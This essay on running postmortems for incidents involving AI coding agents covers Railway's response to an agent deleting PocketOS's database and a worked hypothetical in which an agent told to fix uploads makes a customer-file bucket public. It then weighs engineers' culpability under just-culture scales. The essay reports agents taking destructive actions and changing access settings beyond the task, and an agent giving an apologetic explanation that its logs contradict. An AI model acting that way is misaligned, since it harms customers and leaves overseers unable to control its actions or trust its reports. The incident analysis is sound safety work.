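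AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. AI tools had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems failed to restart as expected after staff patched them. The published accounts don't show that AI caused any of the outages. Microsoft has a reason to clear AI tools because it sells them, but that isn't evidence against its statement. The "latent defect" explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover why nobody found the defect between the summer and November.

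### Whether the vendor belongs in the review

After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Abdelwahab published a response for Railway that mostly avoided naming a culprit. Abdelwahab criticized Railway's deletion command and how the company issued access tokens, but didn't call the customer careless for leaving a token on a computer, and wrote that the criticisms weren't "a knock on agents or the people building with them".

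Railway also had information that PocketOS lacked. The old deletion command made the backups look unavailable on the customer's dashboard, but Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disaster recovery, and it restored the database. If PocketOS had investigated alone, it might have recorded the loss as permanent. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the results.

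Railway's post is less satisfactory as a postmortem. Railway blames the agent in the headline, "Your AI wants to nuke your database", and doesn't explain why the dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours but the command didn't. It had fixed that difference by the time it published the post. On tokens, it promises only to "take another look" at the process and names no owner or date. Much of the rest of the post promotes Railway's own tools for agents.

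Sidhu and colleagues give a general reason to involve vendors: the signs of an AI incident may be spread across several companies, and no single one sees them all. But a vendor also has a product to defend, and engineers may speak less freely in front of an outsider. Vendors also have reason to stay away, because what they say could be taken as an admission of fault. Tom's Hardware, for example, read Railway's post as appearing to admit some culpability.

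A reasonable compromise is to hold the first meeting without the vendor, then send it written questions and the relevant logs with customers' details removed. One of its engineers can join a later meeting for the part about its product. The vendor may correct facts in the draft but shouldn't have to approve it. If the vendor needs to change something, the postmortem should name the person at the company who will follow up.

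### A storage bucket left public for 11 days

Suppose the online shop lets customers upload photos and receipts when they return damaged goods. It keeps the files in a *storage bucket*, a container on a cloud provider's servers. The site saves each file, then reads it back to show a preview. One Monday, while removing old permissions, the platform team accidentally removes the one that lets the site read the bucket. The previews fail, and customers see a message saying their upload didn't work.

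An engineer tells a coding agent to "fix the failing uploads". The agent rewrites much of the upload code and changes two settings so that anyone on the internet can read the storage bucket. Upload previews work again. A reviewer approves the 900 changed lines in four minutes, and the change goes live that afternoon. The company's security scanner can warn about public buckets, but the vendor leaves that warning off by default and nobody had turned it on.

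Eleven days later, a customer reports that their receipt link opens without a login. The on-call engineer closes the bucket within minutes and saves the agent's logs. The bucket holds 14,000 files. Nobody had turned on access logging for it, so the shop can't tell who has read them and has to assume that outsiders have read them all.

When an investigator asks the agent why it made the bucket public, it apologises for putting convenience before security. The log provides a better lead. It shows that just before changing the settings, the agent opened an internal guide to storing product pictures, which the shop wants everyone to see, and copied the settings from it. The investigators rerun the task on a test copy of the system, and the agent makes the bucket public in 7 of 10 runs with the guide and 1 of 10 without it. If the guide made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise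 about one time in fifty, so the guide probably contributed. Because the agent also made the bucket public once without the guide, rewriting the guide won't be enough.

The reviewer explains why they approved the change, which the logs don't show. Reading 900 lines at six lines a minute would have taken two and a half hours, and the reviewer had 11 other changes waiting and a manager who wanted every review finished the same day. They read the description and the first file, saw that the tests had passed, and clicked "approve". They add that most of the team treats large agent-written changes this way. A reviewer who expected punishment would have been much less likely to mention this habit.

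The trigger was the lost permission, followed by a task that didn't mention privacy. The agent's freedom to edit access settings amplified the problem by turning a broken preview into a public bucket. The scanner's failure to raise an alert and the missing access log then concealed it. It isn't very surprising that a customer noticed first, since in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, 38.3% of incident reports came from people rather than automated monitors.

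The postmortem gives each person, and the company itself, something to explain and something to do:

| Who | Duty | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating engineer | Say what the change must never do, and read it before review | The task didn't say that the files must stay private. The engineer tested the previews but skipped the settings | By Wednesday, add a test that fails if a stranger can open a customer's file |
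| Reviewer | Approve only what they have had time to judge | Approved 900 lines after reading one file | By Friday, draft a team rule for sending back oversized changes |
| Manager | Give reviewers enough time and name a specialist for customers' data | Set a same-day target and named no specialist | Drop the target today and name a specialist this week |
| Head of the platform team | Keep permissions, scanners, logs and guides safe to rely on | The tidy-up broke the previews, nobody checked the scanner's defaults, and agents could edit access settings | Today, block public access to every bucket except the one for product pictures. Within two weeks, turn on access logs, review every disabled warning and correct the guide |
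| The company, through its chief technology officer | Pay for safeguards and deal honestly with customers | Bought the agent and the scanner but gave nobody time to set them up | Tell the affected customers and any regulator the law requires. Fund the set-up work and check all these remedies after 30 days |

The block on public access matters most, because it would have kept the files private even if everybody had made the same mistakes. It is also worth adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it never to make a bucket public. The agent can't be responsible for that fix, so the head of the platform team should be, and should rerun the test whenever the vendor changes the model. They can also ask the scanner's vendor to turn the warning on by default.

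Somebody also has to confirm that each remedy works. To test the block, they can try to make a test bucket public and check that the attempt fails. Google warns that an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed", so somebody needs to review that too.

### Honest error, risky habit and reckless disregard

An employer should decide on discipline separately from the postmortem, with different people in charge. Otherwise, people may refuse to talk. Dekker describes a pipeline explosion that killed three people in Washington state in 1999. Prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry while safety investigators were still at work, and several employees then refused to answer questions from either. The employer can promise not to discipline people based on what they volunteer in the postmortem, while letting both the postmortem and the disciplinary process use logs and approvals. It should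 also tell them that this promise doesn't bind a court.

The reviewer's manager shouldn't make the decision, because the manager set the target and would look better if the reviewer were at fault. Dekker suggests involving people who know the work. A small panel could include an engineer who reviews similar code and a manager from another department. It should hear the reviewer's side first, as the due-process clause of the Software Engineering Code implies.

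Aviation has a widely used definition of where to draw the line. According to ICAO's *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, slides from the UN's civil aviation agency, a just culture doesn't punish front-line staff for actions and decisions that fit their experience and training. It doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The slides also describe a scale running from honest mistakes through at-risk behaviour to negligence or recklessness. For delegated engineering work, the scale could mean:

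- *Honest error.* The person tried to do the job properly and got it wrong, as a competent colleague might have. The company supports them and fixes the conditions.
- *Risky habit.* The person took a shortcut whose danger they had stopped noticing or thought acceptable, often because colleagues did the same. The company coaches them and removes the reasons for the shortcut. It considers a warning only if they carry on.
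- *Reckless disregard.* The person knew of a serious danger and took the risk without a good reason. The company may discipline them, even for a first offence.

Dekker doubts that any such scale can work by itself, because culpability isn't a fixed property of an act. Under standard guidance, one question is whether someone knowingly broke a procedure, but people often have to adapt procedures to get their work done. The usual definition of negligence relies on "reasonable" care, and someone has to decide what was reasonable. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book, Dekker is sceptical of prosecutors who say that people have nothing to fear if they have done nothing wrong.

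This is a good argument for settling in advance who will judge and for making them give reasons, but not against having categories. Dekker accepts that people can make such judgements. Without categories, a manager can decide case by case according to how angry the customers are. The panel can start with the four questions about authority, information, time and choice.

On the facts so far, the delegating engineer probably made an honest error, though skipping the settings file comes close to a risky habit. The reviewer knowingly approved the change in four minutes without reading it, a risky habit that most of their colleagues shared and the manager's target rewarded. Punishing only the reviewer would mostly teach the rest of the team to keep quiet. The manager also had a risky habit, setting a target without checking what reviewers had to skip to meet it. The platform team seems to have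 made an honest error in accepting the scanner's default settings, unless the installation instructions included a step to check them.

### How the verdict changes with the facts

Suppose there was no target, the reviewer's colleagues usually spent an hour on such changes or sent them back, and two of them had already asked the reviewer to slow down. The four-minute approval would be close to reckless, and a formal warning would be fair. The shop might also stop the reviewer from approving changes until they had more training. Allspaw's essay for Etsy lists retraining alongside blame and punishment as a response that makes engineers fall silent, so the shop should reserve this restriction for repeated conduct.

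If the reviewer had written "I checked the access settings" without doing so, the false statement would deserve discipline even if the bucket had stayed private. But the panel should be careful with the evidence, because even if the review tool has no record of the reviewer opening the settings file, they could have read it in their own editor.

The verdict on the delegating engineer depends largely on what they knew. An engineer who saw the public setting, knew that the bucket held receipts, and released the change anyway to meet a deadline acted recklessly, even if they planned to fix it the following week. An engineer who saw the same setting could have made an honest error if the bucket's name suggested that it held only product pictures.

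If somebody had switched off the scanner warning that afternoon to get the change through, that would be a wilful violation. Suppose instead that an engineer had switched it off a year earlier because it raised 200 false alarms a week, and had told the manager. That might be a risky habit or even a sensible decision, and the manager would share responsibility.

The same test must apply to managers. If reviewers had twice told the manager in writing that they couldn't read large changes in time, and the manager had kept the target, the manager would have known about the danger. That would make the manager the person most likely to deserve discipline and weaken the case against the reviewer.

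Consequences should also depend on what people do after a mistake. If the delegating engineer had noticed the public bucket on the second day and reported it at once, they would have spared customers nine days of exposure and earned some thanks. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer undid it immediately and received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting. An engineer who noticed the bucket and said nothing would deserve discipline for staying silent, but not for the original error.

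The number of files that strangers read shouldn't change the verdict. The reviewer would still have approved 900 lines in four minutes if the customer had written within an hour and nobody else had found the bucket, or if all 14,000 files had turned up for sale. In the second case, the shop would owe its customers much more, and its directors would probably want to dismiss somebody. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* expects only a very small proportion of people's actions to be criminal matters, and a company that finds recklessness after every expensive failure is probably judging people by the cost. The panel can reduce this danger by judging each person's conduct before it hears how much harm followed.
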